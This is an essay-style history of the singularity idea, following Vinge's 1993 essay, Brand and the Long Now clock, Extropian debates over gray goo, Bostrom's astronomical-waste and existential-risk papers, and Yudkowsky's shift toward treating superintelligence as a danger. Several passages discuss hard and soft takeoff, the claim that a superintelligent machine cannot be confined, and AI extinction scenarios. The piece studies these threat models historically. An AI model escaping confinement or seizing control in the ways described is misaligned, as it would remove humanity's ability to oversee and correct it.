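The singularity has the clearest path into AI safety of any idea from the 1990s networks, and Yudkowsky and his co-founders named the Singularity Institute after it. The idea came from Vernor Vinge, a San Diego mathematician and novelist. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own essays, Vinge describes an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Most later writers cite the talk he gave at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre on 30 and 31 March 1993. Stewart Brand, who brought a version of the talk to the *Whole Earth Review*, later hoped that Long Now's ten-thousand-year clock would cure the short-sightedness that belief in a singularity can encourage.

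### Vinge's argument

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four ways it might happen:

- People might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
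- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

AI safety research has mostly focused on computers. Vinge thought people would probably reach superhuman intelligence more easily by merging with machines, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He had also hoped this path would be safer. But in *Technological Singularity*, the version he revised for the magazine, he admitted that enhancing individuals could produce "a rather sinister elite", and that a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than a creature descended from predators.

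Vinge drew on evolution to explain why progress would then speed up. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, because each experiment has to happen in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments much faster than humans do would bring a similar speedup, and it could design a still better mind in less time than the last one took.

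This is also why prediction fails. Ordinary forecasts assume that nothing much smarter than people will be making the decisions. Once that stops being true, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first. They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they met "an opaque wall across the future" only a few decades away.

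Good's intelligence explosion covers only part of Vinge's singularity, since it describes runaway improvement but not the limits on what anyone can know afterwards. Vinge credited Good with "the essence of the runaway" but thought he had avoided its worst consequence, that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good also thought the machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

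Ray Kurzweil, who later made the word "singularity" famous, thinks technology has grown exponentially for centuries and will continue to do so. An exponential curve has no special point. Something that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold every twenty, but it never becomes infinite. In a runaway like Vinge's, the doubling time itself shrinks. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to four years. The curve therefore rises without limit as it approaches the four-year mark, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Physical limits would stop any real machine well short of infinity, but the sum shows why Vinge expected a break where Kurzweil expects very steep but continuous growth.

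### The dates, and what Vinge later added

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

As of December 2026, the early bound has held, and about four years remain before the late one. A looser forecast in the same essay, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, had not clearly come true by its deadline in March 2023. AI systems now outdo nearly everyone at some kinds of intellectual work, including parts of mathematics. They also do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which is how Vinge expected the runaway to begin, but people still direct that work, and the systems' abilities remain uneven. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge,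 2007) gives a stricter definition, creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and by that test the singularity has not happened. Vinge, who died in 2024, may still be right about the dates.

Vinge (2013) reprinted the essay in *Technological Singularity* with notes he had written in 2003. In the notes, he still thought the date range reasonable, but now believed that the best argument against him was about software, because engineers might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never learn to organise it.

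The notes also distinguish a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or more than a century. People could plan for a soft takeoff and experiment with it, but a hard takeoff would be very difficult to plan for. Vinge thought the worst case was an arms race between two nation-states with separate Manhattan projects. AI safety researchers still argue about takeoff in these terms.

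### How the essay travelled

In his introduction to the magazine version of Vinge's essay, Brand wrote that the idea had "haunted" him since he read Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. He had invited Vinge to write for an issue he was guest-editing, apparently the summer 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. Vinge answered that he had just given a paper on the subject, and later sent a revised copy, which ran in the winter issue. This is documented contact, and Brand comes close to stating a debt to Vinge. The idea came from San Diego and from science fiction, and the Whole Earth circle gave it readers. The magazine's interest lasted, and Stross (2002), in *Re: [CULTURE] Vinge in Esquire*, told the Extropians that it was planning a whole issue on the singularity for the following spring, with Vinge, Bruce Sterling and Jaron Lanier among the invited writers.

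For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea, several of whom would later matter to AI safety. The invitees included Bostrom, Drexler, Yudkowsky, Kevin Kelly and Good. Thirteen commented, and Vinge replied to them. He and anyone else who wanted to join then argued about the idea on the Extropians' list for two weeks in September 1998.

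Bostrom's comment proved important. He thought the word "singularity" combined three separate claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would appear, and that nobody could know anything about the world afterwards. He took the first two seriously but was not at all sure about the third. He pointed out that if it were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help. He suggested that people could predict a lot about what came next from the values of whoever built the superintelligence.

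Research on superintelligence safety depends on something like Bostrom's answer. Vinge seems to have half accepted it already, because he compared the singularity to an avalanche and said that people could still choose the initial conditions. But he doubted that anyone could confine or forbid a superintelligent machine, and he was unsure what the right nudge would be.

### Hillis's clock

The computer designer Danny Hillis saw the same wall across the future. He wrote in *Wired* that the future had been "shrinking one year, per year" for his entire life. When he was a child, people talked about what would happen by 2000, and three decades later they still did. The year 2005 seemed too far away to plan for, and 2030 too far away even to think about. Those years are also the two ends of Vinge's range, perhaps by coincidence. Hillis used Vinge's word, "singularity," for the point where all the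 rising curves seemed to meet, and then proposed building a ten-thousand-year clock.

Hillis had worked in AI as a co-founder of Thinking Machines Corporation, which in August 1992 held the workshop "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". According to Vinge's essay, most participants accepted an estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, while a minority thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. In a Web of Stories recording, Hillis says he began planning the clock seriously in the summer between leaving Thinking Machines and joining Disney. Brand told him that he would need help and that they would have to make a foundation.

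The plan was for a mechanical clock about eight storeys high that would tick once a year and sound once a century. The Christian Science Monitor's *A challenge to think in multimillennial terms* reports that a cuckoo would come out every millennium. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Clock of the Long Now*, forwarded to the Extropians a *Wall Street Journal* item reporting that the cuckoo would come out once every 10,000 years and that the clock would be inside a small mountain in eastern Nevada. The *Journal* put the cost at $10 million and listed Bill Joy and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, among the backers. The project later moved to a mountain in West Texas.

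The foundation's founders chose ten thousand years because about that long has passed since the last ice age ended and civilisation began. In their statement of purpose, which Chen (2001) sent to the Extropians' list as *Fwd: The Long Now Foundation*, they complained that civilisation was "revving itself into a pathologically short attention span". They wanted "slower/better" thinking to balance the usual "faster/cheaper".

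### Brand's case against the near horizon

Brand devoted a chapter of his book on the clock to Vinge's idea. As Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, lays it out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many people have come to believe that technology is accelerating towards a point beyond which the future is drastically unpredictable. Some enthusiasts even agree on a date, around 2035.
2. These people measure the near future in months and the distant future in years. They treat whatever lies decades away as unknowable, which is a stronger claim than that nobody knows it yet.
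3. Speed then becomes admirable. Haste turns "from a vice to a virtue", and people praise as decisive what they would once have called reckless.
4. Some people ride the newest technology out of sight and others fall behind, until only those near the front can understand the world.

The argument holds even if the singularity never happens, because "the mere prospect" of it is enough to change behaviour. Brand hoped that humanity would avoid the singularity and that early warnings and built-in correctives would help.

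The weak part of Brand's argument is his claim that believing the future is unknowable makes people hurry. His only evidence was the mood of the time, and in the late 1990s people in technology had plenty of other reasons to hurry, most of them financial. The belief might as easily make someone more careful. Vinge himself wrote that he would be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. Among the people who later took up his idea, some hurried to build advanced AI and others spent their careers warning against it. Brand's point about planning is stronger, since someone who thinks the world will be unrecognisable in 2035 seems to have little reason to repair an institution that will start to fail in 2060.

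Two years later, at the end of August 2001, Brand sounded less hostile in *Taking the Really Long View*, an interview with Leyden for GBN. He called the singularity a "clear and productive" way to think about the present, in which technologies accelerate one another until "it's a new world every week". He also agreed with Lanier that the talk of hyper-acceleration frightened people and was overwrought. He said that thinking in millennia made total collapse conceivable, because civilisations end quite regularly and the people in them were as clever as anyone now.

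### The Extropians reply

The Extropians knew about the clock early, partly through Kelly. *EXTRO 3 News Flash! KEVIN KELLY will speak* (More, 1997) announced him as a speaker at their conference in San Jose that August, and Anders Sandberg later reminded the list of Kelly's talk on time capsules, which rarely last even a few years.

Yudkowsky first responded to the clock half-jokingly. As a "Singularitarian" he was "fundamentally opposed" to it, but he also found it encouraging. Vanished races in science fiction leave behind vast relics of no obvious use, so the clock's appearance might mean that humanity was getting ready to vanish. Sandberg (2000) was friendlier in *Re: Clock of the Long Now*. He wrote that transhumanists hoped for very long lives and enormous projects, so anything that got people to see a millennium as a short time was "in a way a small victory" for them.

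In *The Long Now*, from March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) put himself on the short list for the post of "Arch-Nemesis of the Long Now". He expected human history to end within twenty years, by 2020. Yet he wanted the clock built, and said he was proud of a species that would build one. The money bothered him. By then he was putting the cost at $40 million, and he could not see why rich people would pay that for an object meant to encourage everyone to slow down while Foresight struggled to support itself. He asked the same question on behalf of the Singularity Institute, which he formally co-founded four months later.

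In a January 2001 thread titled "Stewart Brand's The Clock of the Long Now", Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the singularity "the Spike", asked how the book treated it. Sandberg (2001), who had liked the book, answered that Brand and his colleagues disliked the singularity as a planning horizon because it made people discount the long future, and that they saw it as one scenario among others and possibly one to avoid.

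Broderick (2001) then found a copy and was unimpressed. He objected that Hillis had described the end of everything we know and then, "with no further argument", gone on to plan a clock. As Broderick read him, Brand saw a tsunami coming and intended to sit it out. "Somehow, I don't think he gets it," Broderick wrote. He did admire a chart in the book, which an engineer at Hughes Aircraft had drawn for discussions about military contracting. It showed technologies that each rise, level off and give way to a stronger successor, at ever shorter intervals. *Immortality decay* (Tymes, 2001) quotes Broderick's further complaint that Brand should have noticed how "self-rewriting AIs" would change everything, including the point of his project.

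Sandberg's second reply (2001) is the fairest account of the disagreement. He wrote that Brand was taking the long view, in which change has nearly always been smooth, disasters have been local and humans have stayed human. The Extropians thought this pattern would not last forever. Sandberg compared the singularity to a bifurcation in mathematics, where a small, steady change in one quantity suddenly produces a different kind of behaviour. Both sides agree about the past, so the evidence of ten thousand years cannot settle whether the pattern will continue.

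Brand (2001) then wrote to the list, thanking its members for "the delicious dialogue". He said that his book took much longer lives for granted, but that "life extension is not youth extension". In a second message, sent from a GBN address and preserved in Nichols (2001), *Re: The Clock of the Long Now*, he guessed that someone a thousand years old would be "weary, jaded, tired, bored, suicidal". Yudkowsky (2001) answered that a mind would need changes at the level of thought to last so long, and asked whether it might stay young if it kept growing. Vinge had said much the same in the essay Brand published, writing that a mind that never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years.

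Yudkowsky's other reply (2001) is a better defence of the clock than Brand had offered on the list. He wrote that the clock's message is that somebody "cared enough about the future" to send it to people whose world would be different, and that anyone who only wanted something changeless could look at the night sky.

This exchange, which was about old age, is the most direct contact on record between a founder of GBN and a founder of AI safety. Nobody in it changed his mind about machines, and it would be a stretch to say that either man took ideas from the other.

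### The argument moves to Long Now

Long Now later invited critics of the singularity, and its inventor, Vinge, to speak in San Francisco. In *The Singularity*, Sterling (2004) called the idea an "end-of-history notion" that was showing its age. He said it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. This was a weak criticism, because Vinge had said he would be surprised to see the singularity before 2005.

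Sterling had a stronger argument about the word "intelligence". If it is left undefined, he said, it is easy to divide by zero and get infinite speed. He also thought the idea of a singularity flattered clever people by promising them more of what they already had, and excused them from politics, since they would not need to persuade voters or raise funds if change would follow a smooth line on a graph anyway. He doubted that there would be one moment of change. If singularities came, he expected several, on different schedules, and thought most things would seem banal to the people living through them.

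That is a fair list of what believers in the singularity overlooked. Picturing it as a single wall leaves little room for a long, uneven period in which some jobs, countries and institutions change much faster than others. Sterling still took the danger seriously, saying that human cognition "becoming industrialized" really worried him. He had also poked fun at the clock in *The Ten-Thousand-Year Clock and Library*, a speech to Long Now in July 2000, making its supporters laugh with the problems it was likely to have within a decade or so.

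Vinge's turn came on 15 February 2007, and he began with a difficulty. If the singularity happens, long-term thinking is impractical almost by definition, since what follows is as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. So he spoke about futures without one. In all of them software never catches up with hardware, huge projects fail, and by 2040 elderly nerds are asking where the singularity went. He called this the Age of Failed Dreams, and offered three ways it might continue:

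- In "A Return to MADness", nations under environmental stress go back to threatening one another with nuclear weapons, and one bad afternoon ends civilisation.
- In "The Golden Age", the population settles at around three billion, education spreads, and people live long, healthy lives that give them a personal stake in coming centuries.
- In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries follow one another for tens of thousands of years.

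Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, but he still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Software failure looks much less likely in 2026 than it did in 2007, now that AI systems write a good deal of software themselves. His point that humanity has only one history to learn from has held up better. He said this leaves humanity with little idea how dangerous nuclear deterrence is or how quickly it could recover from a collapse. He wanted self-sufficient settlements off the Earth, partly as insurance and partly to give humanity more histories to study.

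According to Long Now's summary of the talk, Vinge said during the questions afterwards that he doubted AIs would exterminate people, because wise ones would keep humans as a backup. When someone asked how long the machines would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, he answered, "About four hours."

### Long-term thinking and longtermism

The Long Now Foundation uses "long-term thinking" to mean a habit its members want to spread, like that of a forester who plants oaks for someone else's grandchildren. The members do not rank causes or ask anyone to count future people.

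Longtermism is a claim in moral philosophy, and it demands much more than Long Now's call for long-term thinking. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend a strong form of it, on which the most important thing about an action is, in many situations, its effect on the long-run future. They argue that an enormous number of people could exist in the ages to come, and that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. A forester who plants trees for later generations need not accept any of that. The paper's title uses Long Now's favourite phrase, perhaps by coincidence, but its conclusion often leads people in a different direction. Brand complained that the urgent keeps displacing the important, whereas a longtermist who thinks the coming decades will decide everything has to treat something urgent as most important.

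There is little evidence that longtermism came from Long Now. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017, largely to replace clumsy phrases such as "people interested in x-risk reduction", so he was naming a group that had already formed around existential risk. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet*, a sceptical post on an effective altruism forum, reports that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* acknowledges Long Now, along with the Haudenosaunee principle of considering the next seven generations. That acknowledgement falls short of saying that the idea came from Long Now. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) leans mainly on Bostrom, the philosopher Derek Parfit and the astronomer Carl Sagan, none of whom got his views from the clock project. The two traditions are similar and have had some contact, but longtermism seems to descend from Bostrom.

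Long Now's recent programme does not suggest much influence in the other direction. The Play Podcasts listing, which runs to February 2026, includes a Long Now talk on AI by the scholar Kate Crawford. Crawford placed AI image models in a history that starts with Renaissance perspective, and compared the industry to earlier ones that took more from the land than they gave back. Kelly asked her what a responsible, non-extractive AI might look like. This is only one talk, but it treats AI as part of a continuing history, whereas a longtermist would be inclined to ask whether AI will end that history.

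### The arithmetic of astronomical waste

The founding calculation is in a short paper, *Astronomical Waste*, in which Bostrom (2003) asks how many lives are lost for each moment that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. He takes the supercluster to hold about ten trillion (10¹³) stars.

His bolder estimate assumes that minds can run on computers. Very advanced technology might draw 10⁴² operations per second from one star, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10²⁵ minds per star. The cautious estimate sticks to biological people and allows 10¹⁰, or ten billion, for each star. If a life lasts about a century, the totals come out like this:

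| | Minds on computers | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

Even by the cautious estimate, each second of delay means losing more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom acknowledges that this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but he concludes that whether settlement happens at all matters far more than when, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause lasts years or decades.

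If a settled supercluster would support N lives a year for T years, a delay of d years loses N × d lives, and raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point gains 0.01 × N × T expected lives. The two are equal when d is 0.01 × T, whatever the value of N, so the conclusion is the same for computer minds and biological people. If T is a billion years, one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which is Bostrom's figure and a thousand times the period Long Now's clock is meant to run.

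Brand might have been surprised that Bostrom, a regular on the Extropians' list who took the singularity seriously, had concluded that a believer should accept almost any delay for a little more safety. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* shows how completely that half of the paper's argument prevailed. Writers now often use the title for the loss that extinction would cause, though Bostrom coined it for the loss caused by delay.

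Bostrom's result depends on the moral premise that creating more happy people makes the world better and that people count equally whenever they live. He also considers the view that only people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, matter. Extinction would then take about forty years of life from each of six billion people, which is terrible but comparable with poverty and disease. On this view, if there is even a 1% chance that the singularity, or a breakthrough in life extension, will come soon enough for people now alive to share in an immense future, they have a strong reason to want it quickly, and that reason has to be weighed against safety.

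### A long future that turns on a short present

Together, these ideas form an odd picture in which the future may contain more people than anyone can imagine, yet nearly all of its value depends on what a few people do in the next few decades.

One objection is that living in the most important century would be an extraordinary coincidence. A billion years contains ten million centuries, and many earlier generations also thought theirs was the most important, so the claim invites some suspicion. MacAskill himself has raised this doubt. The usual reply is that early centuries carry more weight than late ones, because people have to survive anything that could end humanity before the rest of its history can happen, and that a century in which people first build minds like their own is not a random draw. This seems right, but it shows only that the present could be special and leaves open how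 sure anyone should be that it is.

Bostrom's figure of ten million years depends heavily on the assumption that a civilisation which survives the present danger will last about a billion years. If it instead faces a 1% chance of destruction every century, forever, it will last about a hundred centuries on average, or ten thousand years, which happens to be the lifespan of the clock. One percentage point of safety today would then be worth a delay of one century. That is still a long delay, but it is a hundred thousand times shorter than Bostrom's, and someone who cares mainly about people alive now might well refuse to wait that long for it.

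Longtermists reply that the risk would probably fall once people had spread to other stars or had machines wise enough to protect them. Vinge's plea for settlements off Earth rests on the same hope. This may be true, but it is a forecast about life after the singularity, when Vinge thought forecasting would no longer work.

Brand's objection was about conduct, and the record of how people have acted is mixed. The total view in Bostrom's paper favors patience, and some people influenced by it have argued for slowing down. Others concluded that if superintelligence was coming anyway, careful people should build it first. Hassabis hoped that a single careful project would build it, and Musk helped start a rival after losing his stake in Hassabis's company. People who wanted to build it first could still be in a hurry while considering the far future knowable and important and accepting the figure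 of 10³⁸ lives.

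## Human extinction as the stake: from nanotechnology to AI

By 2003, when Bostrom calculated how many lives would never be lived if humanity lost its future, people on the Extropians' list had been arguing about extinction for at least six years. They usually discussed molecular nanotechnology, and mainly feared that somebody would build a tiny machine that could copy itself without limit. Those arguments left Yudkowsky wanting to build a superintelligent AI as fast as possible, before the nanotechnology arrived. Several years later, he decided that the AI might be the greater danger.

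### Drexler on danger and defence

The fear goes back to a calculation in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. If a machine could copy itself in a thousand seconds, and every copy did the same, thirty-six doublings in ten hours would produce about 68 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of raw material long before. The same growth that would make goods almost free would also make an escaped machine very hard to stop.

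Drexler thought that a hardy replicator (a self-copying machine) that fed on most organic matter could crowd out real bacteria, drift like pollen and consume the living world in days. People in the field already called this the gray goo problem. He concluded that some accidents with replicators must not happen even once, which is a hard rule for engineers because they learn a good deal from accidents.

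He also worried about deliberate use. A government could design replicators as programmable germs. With replicators and AI to do its work, it would no longer need its citizens, and might get rid of them.

For the early years, Drexler recommended sealed laboratories and assemblers that could not copy themselves. In the longer run he hoped for "active shields", defensive machines spread through the environment that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells deal with germs. He thought such shields were possible, but an aggressor might be able to attack before the shields were ready, so he wanted cooperating democracies to take and keep the lead in the technology.

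AI was already a major topic in the book, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote the foreword. Drexler expected automated engineering systems to design things far faster than people can, including assemblers and the defences against them. He named both replicators and thinking machines as basic threats to human life, but readers seem to have worried more about the replicators. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply to Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, Toth-Fejel (2000) recalled being depressed about gray goo for months after learning of Drexler's book.

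### The argument over goo

On 18 August 1997 Bostrom, then a student at the London School of Economics, asked the Extropians how to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading. He wrote in *Hanson antiproliferation method?* (Bostrom, 1997) that early nanotechnology might be able to "eliminate all intelligent life on earth" before people had settled anywhere else. He suggested a world government as one possible answer and asked whether anybody had a better one. The suggestion was provocative on a mostly libertarian list. He also dismissed the idea that everyone has a right to a personal nuclear weapon, arguing that each weapon could kill more than a million people and that probably more than one owner in a million would use it.

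Anders Sandberg suggested several active shields, each slightly different from everyone else's. Bostrom asked if anyone had studied whether they would work. He said Drexler had told him that a stable world with nanotechnology was possible. Bostrom tended to agree, but he feared that the only way to reach it might be through a stage no civilisation could survive. Damien Sullivan pointed out that immune systems exist and that flesh-eating bacteria have not taken over.

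Yudkowsky, who was still in his teens, argued that attackers would have the advantage. An enemy could use any weapon, so a city's shield had to withstand nuclear bombs as well as hostile nanomachines. His main argument, which he called "destruction by induction", was that an attacker able to destroy any one cell of a defence could eventually destroy them all, unless the defence grew back faster than it was destroyed. He also argued that a shield would have to be everywhere, down to the Earth's molten core, or the goo would grow wherever the shield was missing.

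Sandberg replied that a defence only has to be strong enough, not invulnerable, since a critic can always imagine something worse, such as a supernova. It can lose some cells if their loss removes the threat. He imagined shields protecting "the himalayas, squirrels and grass". Bostrom sided with Yudkowsky and called the belief that a defence must be possible "blind faith", probably with some ideology behind it.

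List members also debated how well gray goo could fight. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, argued that it is a replicator like any other, which has to preserve and protect itself as well as destroy. Bostrom answered that somebody could design machines purely for destruction. They came to call such machines "black goo", to distinguish weapons from accidents.

Others doubted that the technology would arrive suddenly enough to matter. Carl Feynman estimated that describing the simplest self-copying device would take about a million bits, roughly as much as a car, and engineers needed a long time to learn to build good cars. Forste (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, thought crude designs would be easy to counter, perhaps with a blowtorch, and that good ones would take many engineers many years to develop. He expected designer plagues to kill people well before nanomachines did, and complained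 that parts of the thread looked like "disasturbation".

The sharpest disagreement was over whether the first country to get nanotechnology would take over the world. Mark Grant mocked the idea by quoting imaginary Extropians who were sure, in 1937, that the first nuclear power would do so and, in 1337, that the first gunpowder power would. Yudkowsky answered that gunpowder cannot subdue an enemy within days, and that nuclear weapons, unlike nanotechnology, do not reproduce. He argued that the world might be about as stable as it already was with three or four nanotech powers, but that "We'd be doomed" with more than a hundred, because it would be as if everybody had a nuclear arsenal.

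Nobody in the thread had data, so they argued from analogies. Yudkowsky admitted that his picture of the fighting came partly from Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation in which one stray particle can wreck a huge pattern. He wrote that molecular machines would almost certainly behave differently, but he knew of no better image.

On 3 September, Bostrom (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, listed four points on which he thought the list had nearly agreed:

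1. If research continues, somebody will eventually develop nanotechnology.
2. An immune system against hostile nanomachines would work only if it covered the whole world.
3. Without such a system, life on Earth would soon end if everybody could make nanomachines.
4. A nanotech power with no ethical motives, and with the ability to eliminate its rivals, would gain more than it lost by doing so.

The agreement was weaker than the list suggests. Peter McCluskey objected two days later that the fourth point assumes an attacker who knows the result in advance. An attacker who might fail has to consider that a surviving rival would have every reason to strike back. Finney thought that if ethics sums up long experience of the consequences of actions, reasoning in favor of pre-emptive strikes probably contains a mistake. Bostrom replied that traditional ethics had developed in very different circumstances.

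The subject came up again in February 1998 in a thread called "spears versus shields". The programmer Wei Dai suggested that people could defend themselves by being hard to find. One contributor conceded that no defence has held out forever against attack, but added, "Yet, still we live". This is a fair point, though surviving nuclear weapons for fifty years is weak evidence that humanity would survive a weapon anybody could make.

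### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

In November 1996 Yudkowsky was still an enthusiast. In *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he wrote to someone *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology and recommended the "far more powerful" technologies for enhancing intelligence. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes what changed his mind. By his account, he grew up on books defending technology against people who wanted to regulate it, and he distrusted anyone who talked about risks. In 1997 or 1998, he heard fellow enthusiasts say that nanotechnology would be easy to defend against, and some of them spoke of unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and by the end of the debate he had noticed "for the first time" that the survival of intelligent life was at risk.

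The archive mostly supports this account, but Yudkowsky was less certain and less alone than he remembered. In August 1997 he acknowledged that a city with layered defences might survive a nuclear attack. Bostrom had started the discussion by raising extinction ten days before Yudkowsky wrote "We'd be doomed". The archive shows contact between them, and Yudkowsky probably got the question from Bostrom's thread, though his essay doesn't mention Bostrom.

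Yudkowsky responded by deciding that people had to go "full steam ahead on AI" to develop it before nanotechnology. In 2008 he saw this as his mistake. He had already planned to build AI quickly, and when he learned of a new danger, he kept the plan and found a new reason for it.

The new reason then shaped the institution Yudkowsky founded. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed a Singularity Institute. He wrote that winning meant creating an AI and that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology". He wanted a seed AI, a program initially less intelligent than people but able to redesign itself, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. If nanotechnology came first, he hoped to have people living in self-sufficient space stations. He also suggested designing a cruder AI in advance, to run as soon as somebody built nanotechnological computers. He wrote that the project's resources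 should go first to preserving the species and only then to saving the six billion individuals then alive.

In January 1999, Yudkowsky told the list that active shields were "a pipe dream" and that humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI". In March he gave humanity at most a 30% chance. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI, but he expected nanotechnological war before 2015. His most optimistic date for finishing his own project was 2006, and he thought war could come as early as 2003.

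Sandberg was still not convinced. He said that expecting a nanotech shield to stop nuclear weapons was like expecting an elevator's safety system to work when somebody blows up the building. He thought the list needed a proper comparison of each weapon with each countermeasure. He had started one with Henrik Öhrström, and reported that effective goo and effective immune systems were "both rather nontrivial" to design. That conclusion, which gave no reason to hurry, seems the best supported of any reached on the list.

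### AI becomes the danger

People on the list had been warning Yudkowsky about AI for some time. In December 1998 Bostrom told him that he was "not at all certain" that a superintelligence would be moral. He argued that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and that a mind might know what is good without wanting to do it. He therefore wanted to build in strong moral drives, tied to a system of values that put great weight on human survival.

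Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He expected that people who wrote values into an AI by hand would make mistakes, which might grow as the AI became more intelligent. A badly worded rule to preserve humans, for instance, could keep people alive forever in misery. He wanted the AI to look for correct answers about morality, and thought it would be immoral even to make sure that it was kind to people. In March, a participant called den Otter told him that he overestimated the danger of nanotechnology and underestimated that of superintelligence, comparing the two threats to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys".

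Yudkowsky's confidence rested on an argument that he later took apart in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). It went roughly like this:

1. Either life has some meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so that case makes no difference to any decision.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. Philosophers have failed to find it for 2,500 years, so the problem probably needs a superintelligence.
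5. If a superintelligence then wiped out humanity, either that would be the right thing to do or nothing would be right or wrong.

The argument fails at the last step. Yudkowsky had assumed that whatever compels a mind to act must be what people mean by "right", so any sufficiently intelligent mind would feel bound by it. But equally intelligent machines can want different things, so a superintelligence could kill everyone without having discovered that this was good.

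In "A Prodigy of Refutation", another post in the same series, Yudkowsky recalled that he had at first just assumed that a mind that intelligent would know what was right. He went looking for a watertight argument after people on a transhumanist mailing list disagreed with him. As he tells it in "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth", he then used his fear of nanotechnology as an excuse not to examine the resulting argument, since he thought survival depended on getting to superintelligence before "the era of nanoweapons".

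Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. By June 2001, when he released *Creating Friendly AI*, he treated an AI's benevolence as something designers have to get right. Over the next few years he gave up the idea that intelligence brings morality with it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he looked back on a plan that could have caused the catastrophe he wanted to prevent.

He continued to think, as he had in 1998, that writing human values into a machine was extremely hard. In 1998 he took this as a reason not to try, and later as a reason not to build the machine until somebody knew how to do this. His later view is also close to the one Bostrom had put to him in 1998, although nothing in these posts shows that he got it from Bostrom.

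### Bostrom's 2002 definition

Bostrom made the subject academic in 2002 with the paper "Existential Risks", in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft is personal and endurable, and a recession in one country is local and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would either destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

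The second half of the definition is the unusual part, because it counts some futures in which people survive. Bostrom took his four classes partly from T. S. Eliot:

| Class | What happens | Examples from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life ends in a fairly sudden disaster | Misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunch | Humanity survives but can never develop into something greater | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress |
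| Shriek | Something greater develops, but only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable | A flawed superintelligence, a repressive global regime |
| Whimper | An advanced civilisation gradually loses what people value | Evolution that erodes human values |

He ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to end intelligent life, and presented the ranking as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, then nuclear war, then the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth. A gray goo accident came sixth, because engineers could prevent it by making replicators depend on a rare chemical or by not using replicators at all.

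The nanotechnology entry in Bostrom's 2002 paper follows the 1997 debate. Bostrom wrote that destructive machines would be considerably easier to develop than a global immune system against them, so there would probably be a period in which nobody had a defence. This is close to the second and third points of his "near consensus". During the debate, he had told the list that he was planning a paper on nanotechnology and strategy that would "draw material from the fruitful discussions" there. Porter (1998), *Active shields / grey goo URLs*, a reading list from early 1998, includes a page on nanotechnology from Bostrom's website, next to the chapter on danger from *Engines of Creation*. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom thanked Curt Adams, who had argued with Yudkowsky about nuclear weapons in the 1997 thread, and an audience at a 2001 Foresight gathering in Palo Alto. He acknowledged these influences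 himself, so the link between the debate and this part of the paper is very clear.

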